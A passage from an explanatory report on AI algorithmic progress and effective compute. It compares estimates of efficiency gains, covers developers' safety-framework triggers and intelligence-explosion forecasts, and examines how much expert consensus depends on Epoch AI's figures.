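| Better data, including distillation | Important, but no overall number |
| New kinds of training, such as reasoning | Not really measurable as efficiency |

Byrnes checked the breakdown against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat cost $73 to train, while GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. He splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8 from data. Only the learning algorithm and the data reduce the FLOP needed, together by a factor of 40, or 1.7 a year. This split is not evidence for the breakdown, though, because he chose the factors so that they would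 multiply to 600.

Byrnes also doubts a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years. Commenters pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate and that earlier rates may have been lower. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a developer buys more chips, utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and engineers bring it back to 60%. The developer might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who assumes steady utilisation has already counted that gain as growth in compute.

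A commenter supported part of this with published utilisation figures, which ranged from 30% to 55% between 2019 and 2025 with no strong trend. The commenter also thought Byrnes was underestimating new algorithms, because Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful, while DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Moonshot had published many more. One of these, an optimizer called Muon, might be worth a factor of 2 by itself, according to the commenter. A co-author replied that the paper covered only 2012 to mid-2023. Byrnes raised his estimate for the core algorithm from 3–5 times to about 10 times.

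Another example from that commenter shows how hard it is to separate the effects of algorithms from those of data. DeepMind's Gopher models of 2021 reached the same score on a common-sense test as two model families from 2023, with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter interpreted this as a large gain from methods unrelated to distillation or paid experts. Byrnes replied that Gopher's dataset contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, because the models differed in both data and training.

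Some of the dispute is about what to call an algorithmic gain. One reader wanted to include synthetic data, because a better algorithm produces it, and noted that practice problems for reasoning training would be useless without the training method. In such cases the gain depends on both the data and the method, and there may be no correct way to divide it between them.

### Catching up, pushing the frontier and testing an idea

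People use "algorithmic progress" for three quantities. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the largest new models. Fixed-scale progress is the gain from new methods over old ones at a set amount of compute. All three would be equal if every improvement gave the same gain at every scale and everyone used the same methods. They differ because of scale dependence, distillation and differences between developers.

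| Quantity | Estimates | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up | Hernandez and Brown (image recognition); Ho and colleagues' lines through the cheapest models; Scher | 1.7×; 10×; 16 or 60× |
| Frontier | Ho and colleagues, 2024 and 2025; Whitfill and colleagues; Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation | 2.7 and 6×; 3.5×; 2.1 to 2.2× |
| Fixed scale | Patel and Han, up to 10^19 FLOP; Forethought's calculation at 10^18 | 1.57×; 1.9× |

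Catch-up progress is the easiest kind to observe, because both models exist. Aaron Scher, in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives the example of two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The later one was more capable and took about a tenth of the training compute, which implies a roughly 40-fold fall per year. But it also wrote far more text per question and cost more to run. Critics argued that such comparisons overstate progress, because newer models rely on extra computation while answering and may be tuned to the tests. Even so, one critic predicted a further 13-fold fall over the following year.

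The price study by Gundlach and colleagues also measures catch-up, but in the cost of running models. It found gains of about 3 times a year, most of which Byrnes attributes to distillation. A commenter objected that distillation should cut costs only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes answered that large models keep improving, so a small model of a given size has a better teacher each year.

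Frontier progress is harder to measure, because nobody has trained an old design with today's compute. In their 2024 and 2025 studies, Ho and colleagues instead assume the same gain at every scale, so they cannot detect whether the gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues drop that assumption but have to extrapolate from tiny models. Model size and date are too closely correlated in the 2024 data to separate the effect of new methods from that of compute. One commenter noted that this should be possible in principle, because the data include many Transformers of different sizes and dates.

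Mertens and colleagues estimate that training compute explains 80 to 90% of the performance of frontier models on MMLU-Pro. They calculate that the training compute of the top model grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. That looks too high, because Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and even Epoch AI's larger estimate for GPT-4.5 is only 250 times that. If compute grew 250-fold or less, better methods would account for more of the improvement.

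Fixed-scale estimates come from controlled experiments and are the most precise, but each applies only to the scale and changes it tested. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used a public contest in which entrants train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible. With the data and model size held fixed, algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year. This is close to Patel and Han's 1.57, but partly by coincidence, because most of their gain came from better data, which the contest did not allow.

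Ho's best guess of tenfold a year is a catch-up estimate, because it concerns the compute needed to reach a given capability. Some of that gain comes from copying larger models, so a developer at the frontier does not necessarily get ten times as much out of its compute each year.

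## Effective compute: multiplying a known quantity by an uncertain one

Effective compute lets forecasters combine growth in training compute with gains in efficiency by multiplying the two. If a developer uses 5 times as much training compute as last year and its methods are 10 times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 50-fold. The new model should then be as capable as one trained with last year's methods and 50 times last year's compute.

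Hernandez and Brown made an early calculation of this kind in their 2020 study of image recognition. They multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold efficiency gain, and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. The 300,000-fold figure depends on a high estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute. With the lower estimate in Epoch AI's current table, effective compute would have grown only about 35,000-fold. Compute was therefore the less certain factor in this calculation, whereas for today's language models it is efficiency.

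### Forecasts and safety policies

Forecasters use effective compute to estimate when AI will reach a given level of capability. Researchers who model automated AI research use it to connect research effort to better AI. Some developers also used it to decide when to retest their models for dangerous capabilities.

The first version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, from May 2024, aimed for a new round of tests with every sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment once a model had 4 times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for them.

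Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement on relevant tasks that would have come from training the baseline model with K times the compute. A developer with good scaling curves can measure this without estimating efficiency separately, but Anthropic called the measurement an open research question. An earlier version of the policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one, and Anthropic later admitted that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

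Both companies have since dropped these triggers. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. It now mentions effective compute only in a footnote, which gives the example of a year with 3 times the compute and 3 times the efficiency, for a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires tests before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version is materially more capable.

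OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no effective-compute trigger either. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and distilled models with unexpectedly large capability gains. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was under way, so the rules may soon change.

A developer can test the model it has just built, so it has little need for a proxy like effective compute. Forecasters still rely on it because they are interested in models that don't exist yet.

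### Fifty times a year, within a factor of five

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 5 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Anson Ho's best guess for efficiency, in a post for Epoch AI, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Suppose that the errors are independent and that both estimates are log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The standard deviations, in orders of magnitude, are then:

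training compute: log(6 ÷ 4) ÷ (2 × 1.645) = 0.054

efficiency: log(50 ÷ 2) ÷ (2 × 1.282) = 0.545

The logarithms add when the growth rates multiply, so their variances add too:

√(0.054² + 0.545²) = 0.548

Effective compute grows about 50-fold a year, with an 80% interval of roughly 10-fold to 250-fold. Uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency accounts for 99% of the variance in this estimate (0.545² ÷ 0.548²).

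| What is uncertain | 80% interval for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Both | 10 to 250× a year |
| Only efficiency | 10 to 250× a year |
| Only training compute | 43 to 59× a year |

Knowing training compute exactly would leave the interval almost unchanged, and even a fairly large error in it would matter little. For example, if training compute grew only 3.6 times a year, as the reported figure for GPT-6 suggests, the central estimate would drop from 50 to 36.

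The errors probably aren't independent, because most estimates of efficiency rely on compute data. An analyst who overestimates the growth of compute will attribute less of the improvement to better methods, so the two errors partly cancel. But even if they always moved in exactly opposite directions, the interval would narrow only to about 12 to 210.

A more serious problem is that Ho's tenfold rate measures efficiency gains in matching existing capabilities, while the fivefold rate measures compute growth in the largest new models. Estimates of efficiency gains at the frontier range from about 2.2 to 6 times a year, which would mean effective compute grows 11 to 30 times a year.

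The uncertainty grows quickly over several years. Growth of 50 times a year multiplies to 125,000 times over three years. If the true rate is steady but unknown, the 80% interval for that total runs from about 1,000 to 16 million. If the average rate were known and only varied randomly from year to year, fast and slow years would partly cancel, and the interval would be about 7,600 to 2.1 million. The wider range is more realistic because nobody knows the average.

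### When more compute creates the efficiency gain

Multiplying the two growth rates makes sense only if they are separate, and they are not if the efficiency gain grows with training compute C. If the gain is k × C^β, then:

effective compute = k × C^(1 + β)

The slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the Transformer and the LSTM give a β of about 0.39. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of Transformer as last year with 5 times the compute. Its efficiency gain over an LSTM rises by a factor of 5^0.39, or 1.9, so its effective compute rises by a factor of about 9. In the usual accounting, the factor of 5 would count as compute growth and the 1.9 as research progress, though nobody improved the method. If compute stopped growing, this efficiency gain would stop growing too.

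If Forethought's calculation for a fixed 10^18 FLOP is right, about half of the measured progress between 2017 and 2025, counted in orders of magnitude, required larger training runs.

This matters for proposals to limit AI by limiting training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, the gain over five years would be 243-fold, and a capped run could then match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP using today's methods. That is one reason the proposal would also restrict research. At the fixed-scale rate of 1.9 times a year, the five-year gain would be only 25-fold, so the cap would limit capabilities more effectively without restrictions on research.

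Scale dependence makes it harder to do the opposite, which is to slow algorithmic progress while letting compute grow. Forethought discusses one such proposal, under which training runs would reach 10^32 FLOP by 2035. If a method's advantage grows with compute, larger runs make that advantage easier to notice. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer until now, even a terrible first version might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so researchers could hardly miss it.

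Distilled models cause a different problem, because their savings depend on having a good enough model to distill from. If the largest run so far took 10^25 FLOP, multiplying by a saving like DistilBERT's would count the next run of that size as about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, even though no existing model would be that good.

### How far forecasts move

A simple forecast assumes that some capability requires a fixed amount of effective compute and calculates when developers will reach it:

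years = log(required effective compute ÷ today's) ÷ log(annual growth)

In an invented example, the requirement is a million times today's effective compute:

| Efficiency gain per year | Years if training compute grows 5× a year | Years if training compute stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.0 | 19.9 |
| 3× | 5.1 | 12.6 |
| 10× | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 50× | 2.5 | 3.5 |

As long as compute keeps growing, the forecast is less sensitive to efficiency than the interval of 10 to 250 might suggest. The wait depends on the logarithm of the growth rate, so a 25-fold difference in the annual efficiency gain changes the wait from 2.5 years to 6.

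If compute stops growing, efficiency matters much more, and the last column is probably too optimistic. Suppose efficiency improves tenfold a year, and half of that gain, in orders of magnitude, comes from larger runs. With flat compute, the gain would shrink to about 3.2 times a year, and the wait would double from 6 years to 12.

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, which used comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need. Its original median date was around 2050. Ho cites the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated progress in software. Cotra's most recent estimate is probably in the 2030s.

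Cotra chose a low rate because researchers work hard to improve scores on popular benchmarks, and she thought progress might be slower on tasks they weren't aiming at. That is still a fair objection to the high estimates, though Ho gives it only a little weight because models generalise to some extent.

The amount of effective compute required is also unknown, and it can matter more than the growth rate. If effective compute grew 50-fold a year, developers would take 1.8 years to reach a thousand times today's level and 5.3 years to reach a billion times today's level. Better estimates of efficiency would therefore improve these forecasts but would not make them precise.

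### Could automated research accelerate itself?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster without needing more hardware. Whether this could happen depends largely on the returns to software research, usually written r. Doubling all the research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

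Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling efficiency doubles the speed of research, for instance because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the last. If r is 1, research also becomes twice as fast with each doubling, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, and progress slows down.

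This simple version leaves out how efficiently the models run. That efficiency affects how many AI researchers a set of chips can run, and it can improve at a different rate from training efficiency.

Existing estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Analysts calculate r by comparing past progress with past research effort:

r = log(annual growth in efficiency) ÷ log(annual growth in cumulative research)

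Ho credits Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson with pointing out that these estimates assume efficiency grows only 3-fold a year. He thinks replacing 3 with 10 should raise r "several-fold", but by the formula it would raise r by a factor of log 10 ÷ log 3, or 2.1. That is enough to lift an estimate of 0.5 over the threshold. The increase would be smaller if tenfold progress began only recently, because the rate has to cover the same years as the data on research effort.

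The evidence on scale dependence pushes the other way. With hardware fixed, the relevant rate is what research achieves without larger training runs. The table takes a study that assumed 3 times a year and found an r of exactly 1, and changes only the assumed rate:

| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | Ho's guess for catching up | 2.1 |
| 3× | The usual assumption | 1.0 |
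| 2.2× | Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation at the frontier | 0.7 |
| 1.9× | Forethought's calculation at a fixed 10^18 FLOP | 0.6 |
| 1.6× | Small-scale experiments | 0.4 |

The choice of rate alone can decide whether the model predicts an explosion. The lower rates fit the scenario better, but they come from runs about a billion times smaller than today's largest, and most leave out post-training.

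Some models of the explosion include the compute that researchers need for experiments. The need for this compute could be a serious constraint, because small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". But Ho knows of no model that treats larger training runs as a source of software progress in themselves, so he thinks existing models overstate what research alone can do.

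There are several ways around this bottleneck. Automated researchers might find methods that give large gains at a fixed amount of compute, although Ho suspects that people would already have found more of these if they were easy to find. Progress through better data may also depend less on scale, in which case AI systems might improve themselves by building better practice environments for reasoning training.

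Forethought argues that scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely. If each increase in compute makes new methods worthwhile, slow past progress at small scale is weak evidence of what researchers could find at a much larger one. An explosion that began after training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP might draw on methods that are useless at 10^27. This is speculative, since nobody knows whether such methods exist. The scenario also requires an enormous hardware build-out first, even if the explosion itself needs no more chips.

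Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before reviewing this evidence, but he still gives roughly a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. The evidence seems too weak to support a much lower or much higher estimate.

Developers have tried to define thresholds that would show such an acceleration under way. OpenAI's threshold is a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress in overall capabilities, plausibly because of automated research. A footnote gives the example of effective compute growing 81-fold in a year instead of 9-fold. Outside estimates of the current growth rate range from about 10-fold to 250-fold a year, so an outsider using effective compute could not tell 81-fold growth from an ordinary year. Developers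 have a better chance because they can compare their own models over time.

### Why forecasters still use it

Training compute alone is a worse measure than effective compute. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are equal by that measure, although the newer model is far more capable. Ignoring efficiency means assuming that methods never improve, which is one of the few assumptions the evidence clearly rules out.

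Effective compute lets forecasters estimate, at least roughly, what would happen if chip supplies or budgets stopped growing, which they can't do by extending a trend in benchmark scores. The estimate is better if they assume that efficiency gains shrink as compute growth slows.

Effective compute works best as a measure inside a single company, where researchers can train models with old and new methods at several scales and compare them directly. Outside estimates need more explanation, including the baseline method, the scale, and whether the efficiency gain is for matching an old model or building a better one.

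## Which parts of the expert agreement on AI progress are secure

Experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is, or how soon it will change society, mostly agree that developers are using rapidly growing amounts of computing power and getting more out of each unit of it. But most of their figures for these trends come from one organisation, Epoch AI, so the fact that many experts repeat a figure is weak evidence that it has been well tested.

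### Agreement across the debate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and guided by more than 100 experts, puts annual growth at about 5-fold for training compute, 2- to 6-fold for algorithmic efficiency and 2.5-fold for the size of training datasets. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field, reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

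In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject the idea that superintelligence will remake society by itself, and think the speed of human and organisational change will matter more than progress in capabilities. Yet they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to two major inventions, electricity and the internet, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

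People who take explosive progress seriously use similar numbers. Epoch AI notes that several analyses of a software intelligence explosion assume algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which is the central estimate of Ho and colleagues' 2024 study.

Some people also appear on more than one side. Kapoor and Bommasani were in the Safety Report's writing group, along with two researchers from Forethought, which studies intelligence explosions, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Narayanan was a senior adviser. The report states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any of them. Their participation is good evidence that people with very different expectations can accept these figures, but not that each of them has checked the figures.

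### Where the numbers come from

| Text | Claim about inputs | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Training compute grows 5× a year | Epoch AI |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Efficiency grows 2 to 6× a year | Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, which Epoch AI published |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Datasets grow 2.5× a year | A paper with several of the same authors |
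| Stanford HAI | Computing capacity grows 3.3× a year | Epoch AI |
| Analyses of an intelligence explosion | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Ho and colleagues' 2024 study |

The Safety Report also relies on Epoch AI for the claim that compute can keep growing at this pace until about 2030. It cites other sources for some of the related facts, such as Reuters for Meta's spending plans and the International Energy Agency for electricity use.

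Stanford HAI credits Epoch AI for its charts of training compute, chip performance and computing capacity. It says training compute "can be estimated independently" when developers stop reporting it. Here "independently" means independently of the developers, since the estimates are Epoch AI's. Epoch AI says on its website that the AI Index and the UK government cite its research. Those citations show that other institutions trust Epoch AI, but they add no new measurement.

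### When a second expert adds evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman dealt with this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. If the followers would repeat a claim whether or not it was true, an outsider learns nothing from their agreement beyond what the guru's own word was worth. The weight that a second expert adds can be written as a ratio:

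added weight = P(second expert agrees, if the claim is true) ÷ P(second expert agrees, if the claim is false)

Both probabilities are conditional on the first expert having made the claim. If a second expert always agrees with the first, the ratio is 1, so the second expert's agreement adds no evidence.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, replied that experts can depend on a source without following it blindly. An expert who examines a borrowed figure critically, and would have rejected a bad one, adds evidence by accepting it.

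Suppose, for illustration, that Epoch AI publishing a figure triples the odds that it is right. Ten equally reliable, independent estimates that agreed would multiply the odds by 3^10, or about 59,000, while ten authors who copied Epoch AI's figure without checking it would leave the multiplier at 3. If each copier had a 10% chance of noticing a serious error, and never rejected a correct figure, each would multiply the odds by a further 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11. Ten of them would raise the multiplier from 3 to 8.6, provided they didn't all tend to miss the same errors. One analyst who redid the calculation, with a 50% chance of catching an error, would double the odds by confirming the figure, about as much as six or seven copiers would.

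So the agreement is worth more if the people who repeat Epoch AI's figures would have noticed mistakes in them.

### Mistakes that got through review

The Safety Report's range for algorithmic efficiency suggests that experts don't always notice when a source revises its estimate. The range, 2- to 6-fold a year, roughly matches the interval that Ho and colleagues published in March 2024. But the report cites the later conference version, in which Ho and colleagues widened the interval to the equivalent of 1.5- to 64-fold. The report still gives the old range even though Ho was in its writing group.

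A calculation based on that range also looks wrong. The Safety Report estimates that if efficiency keeps improving at the upper bound of 6-fold a year, developers will need 10 to 100 times less compute for the same capabilities by 2030. But four years at that rate would reduce the compute needed about 1,300-fold. A 10- to 100-fold reduction would require gains of only 1.8- to 3.2-fold a year, around the bottom of the range.

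Stanford HAI reports that global capacity reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its chart shows 16.54 million one quarter earlier. By these figures, capacity rose only 3% in the last quarter, during a building boom, after rising 31% in the quarter before. The data for the last quarter were probably incomplete when Stanford HAI copied them, in which case the true total was well above 17.1 million.

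None of these mistakes affects the claim that inputs are growing fast. But a reviewer could have caught each of them with simple arithmetic, and the Safety Report had far more reviewers than most documents do. It therefore seems safer to assume that when such texts give an individual figure, they are repeating it from a source and not independently confirming it.

### What outsiders have checked

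Anyone can check Epoch AI's data, because it is free to download and licensed for anyone to reuse. It includes a database of more than 3,200 AI systems, as well as data on chips, data centres and companies.

In *Scaling AI* (2023), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used the data to test the compute trend. He kept only models that had used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A line that bent toward slower growth fitted these models far better than a straight one. Epoch AI cited this result in its own 2024 study and found a similar slowdown under a different definition of the frontier.

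So the slowdown is unlikely to be an artefact of one analyst's choices. But Lohn used the same compute estimates as Epoch AI, so the reanalysis could not show whether those estimates were wrong.

Lohn also thought that diminishing returns were starting to discourage larger models, partly because the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. That prediction did less well, since Epoch AI estimates that the record for training compute still grew about 4-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

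According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code behind the efficiency estimate in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, but the numbers barely changed. This supports the calculation more strongly than another citation would, because Whitfill checked the code closely enough to find an error.

Whitfill also showed that differences in efficiency between developers can bias the method's estimate in either direction. Even if the code is correct, the estimate can be wrong when the method's assumptions are false.

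Companies' audited accounts support the spending figures, and Amazon's own count of its Trainium2 chips showed that Epoch AI's estimate was far too high. There is no comparable check on the training compute of most closed models. Outsiders can repeat Epoch AI's arithmetic for GPT-4, but only the people who trained the model know whether the inputs are right.

Some evidence on algorithmic efficiency comes from outside Epoch AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with similar halving times: 8 months from Epoch AI, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from Gundlach and colleagues' study of prices. These rely on different kinds of evidence, so an error in one database could not have produced all three. However, the price study covers the cost of running models, not training them, and Amodei didn't explain how he arrived at his guess.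 The agreement makes rapid improvement more credible but does little to establish the rate for training.

### How much of the agreement survives

The claim that inputs are rising fast does not depend on Epoch AI's databases. The hyperscalers' accounts show capital spending growing by about 70% a year, and Nvidia's show enormous growth in chip revenue. Some developers also publish the sizes of their models and training datasets, which anyone can use to estimate training compute.

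Specific growth rates need more care because they can measure different quantities. The figure of 5 times a year is for the training compute of the largest models, 3.3 is for the stock of all AI chips since 2022, and 2.5 is for quarterly chip sales since 2024. These figures are compatible, but someone who quotes one of them as "the growth of AI compute" can be wrong even if the number is accurate.

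Small differences also become large over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects in one place that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that it could grow roughly 3,000-fold. These figures match three and five years of 5-fold annual growth. The report also mentions a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4 by 2030, which would be about 400 times the compute of Grok 4. All three projections assume rapid growth, but the 3,000-fold increase is 24 times the 125-fold one.

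Claims about how progress divides between hardware and software are much weaker. Ho and colleagues found that better algorithms had contributed roughly half as much as larger amounts of compute, which gives algorithms a third of the total. The share depends on both growth rates:

software share = log(efficiency gain) ÷ [log(efficiency gain) + log(compute growth)]

If training compute grows 5-fold a year, the range of efficiency gains that Ho now considers plausible leads to very different answers:

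| Efficiency gain per year | Software's share of progress |
|---|---|
| 2× | 30% |
| 3× | 41% |
| 10× | 59% |
| 50× | 71% |

Either hardware or software could be responsible for most of the progress. If some software gains appear only in large training runs, part of the progress can't be clearly attributed to either one.

The analysts disagree even more about individual inventions. Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer with almost two years' worth of algorithmic progress and the Chinchilla correction, which rebalanced model size and data, with 8 to 16 months' worth. Together they account for at most 30% of the progress over the eleven years their data cover. Gundlach and colleagues, using experiments, attributed around 90% to the same two inventions. These results cannot support a confident statement about what drove progress.

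Experts openly disagree in their forecasts of whether the trend will continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that growth at current rates is technically feasible until about 2030 if investors keep paying for it.

Epoch AI also expects the main trends to continue through 2030, but an article in its newsletter, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, argues the opposite because larger projects take longer to prepare. A company can rent a small amount of computing power almost immediately, but a data centre costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. A company that finished each project before starting one ten times as large, with three years between them, could scale up its projects by only 2.2 times a year.

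Money may run out first. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, extrapolates the current pace to training systems costing $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. It calls the first borderline plausible and the second out of reach unless AI becomes far more capable by then. Once budgets stop growing, only cheaper computing power can increase the size of training runs, and their growth slows from 3.55 to 1.4 times a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years. If chips improve by 49% a year, as Epoch AI more recently estimated, it would still take 19 years.

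### Steady gains at a rising cost

People who accept all the secure facts can still draw opposite conclusions from them. Optimists expect rapid input growth to keep producing better models, while sceptics see it as a sign that each improvement takes more resources than the last.

Both can be right. Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to some score, whatever the starting point. Compute grows 5-fold a year, which adds 7 points. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year, and the Safety Report puts the cost of a recent frontier run at about $500 million. If nothing changes:

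| Year | Training compute | Cost of the run | Points gained that year | Extra cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | $0.5bn | | |
| 1 | 5× | $1.8bn | 7 | $0.2bn |
| 2 | 25× | $6.1bn | 7 | $0.6bn |
| 3 | 125× | $21bn | 7 | $2.2bn |
| 4 | 625× | $75bn | 7 | $7.7bn |

The optimist can point to the steady 7 points a year, and the sceptic to the last column.

On many real tests, the gains also shrink as scores approach 100%. Lohn converted OpenAI's results on a set of programming problems into dollars. A $10 million training budget gave a success rate of about 64%, and $100 million gave 74%. Extending the curve to $1 trillion gave just over 91%. The ten percentage points between the first two budgets cost an average of $9 million each, while the next 17 would cost an average of nearly $60 billion each.

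Developers had already reached a record of 94.4% on the test by adapting GPT-4, without training anything larger. Methods had improved, while the cost curve showed what money could buy if they stayed the same. The curve is therefore weaker evidence of diminishing returns than it looks.

### What input data cannot settle

Scaling laws use the amount of compute to predict mostly technical measures, such as loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these laws are observed patterns that could break down at larger scales, and that they don't predict how useful a model will be. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted.

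A small technical improvement can also matter a great deal. Lohn uses the example of multiplication, where a model has to get every digit right. A model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right in 11% of cases (0.8^10). At 95% per digit it succeeds in 60% of cases, and at 99% in 90%. A modest gain in per-digit accuracy can therefore make a useless system useful to someone who needs correct answers. How much a company should pay for the last few percentage points depends on what they make possible, which can't be learned from counting chips.

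The rate at which inputs become capability can also change. Epoch AI's combined benchmark index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI gives a single growth rate for training compute since 2020, so a forecaster using only that number would have missed the acceleration.

Experts also underestimated AI progress. In a survey the Safety Report cites, they gave AI a 50% chance of solving 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

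Even a slowdown in an input would be ambiguous. Lohn told Transformer that companies have to divide their computing power between pre-training, post-training and running their models, and that over the previous year they had favored other uses over pre-training. Training runs could stop growing because larger models are no longer worth the money or because developers have found a better use for the same chips, and the training figures would look the same in both cases.

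Deciding between the two readings requires evidence about what AI systems can do and what the results are worth. Kapoor and colleagues argue that even capability tests are misleading when they cover only tasks with easily checked answers, because AI performs much worse on open-ended work. They have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first round, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The group plans to repeat the tests regularly with newer models.
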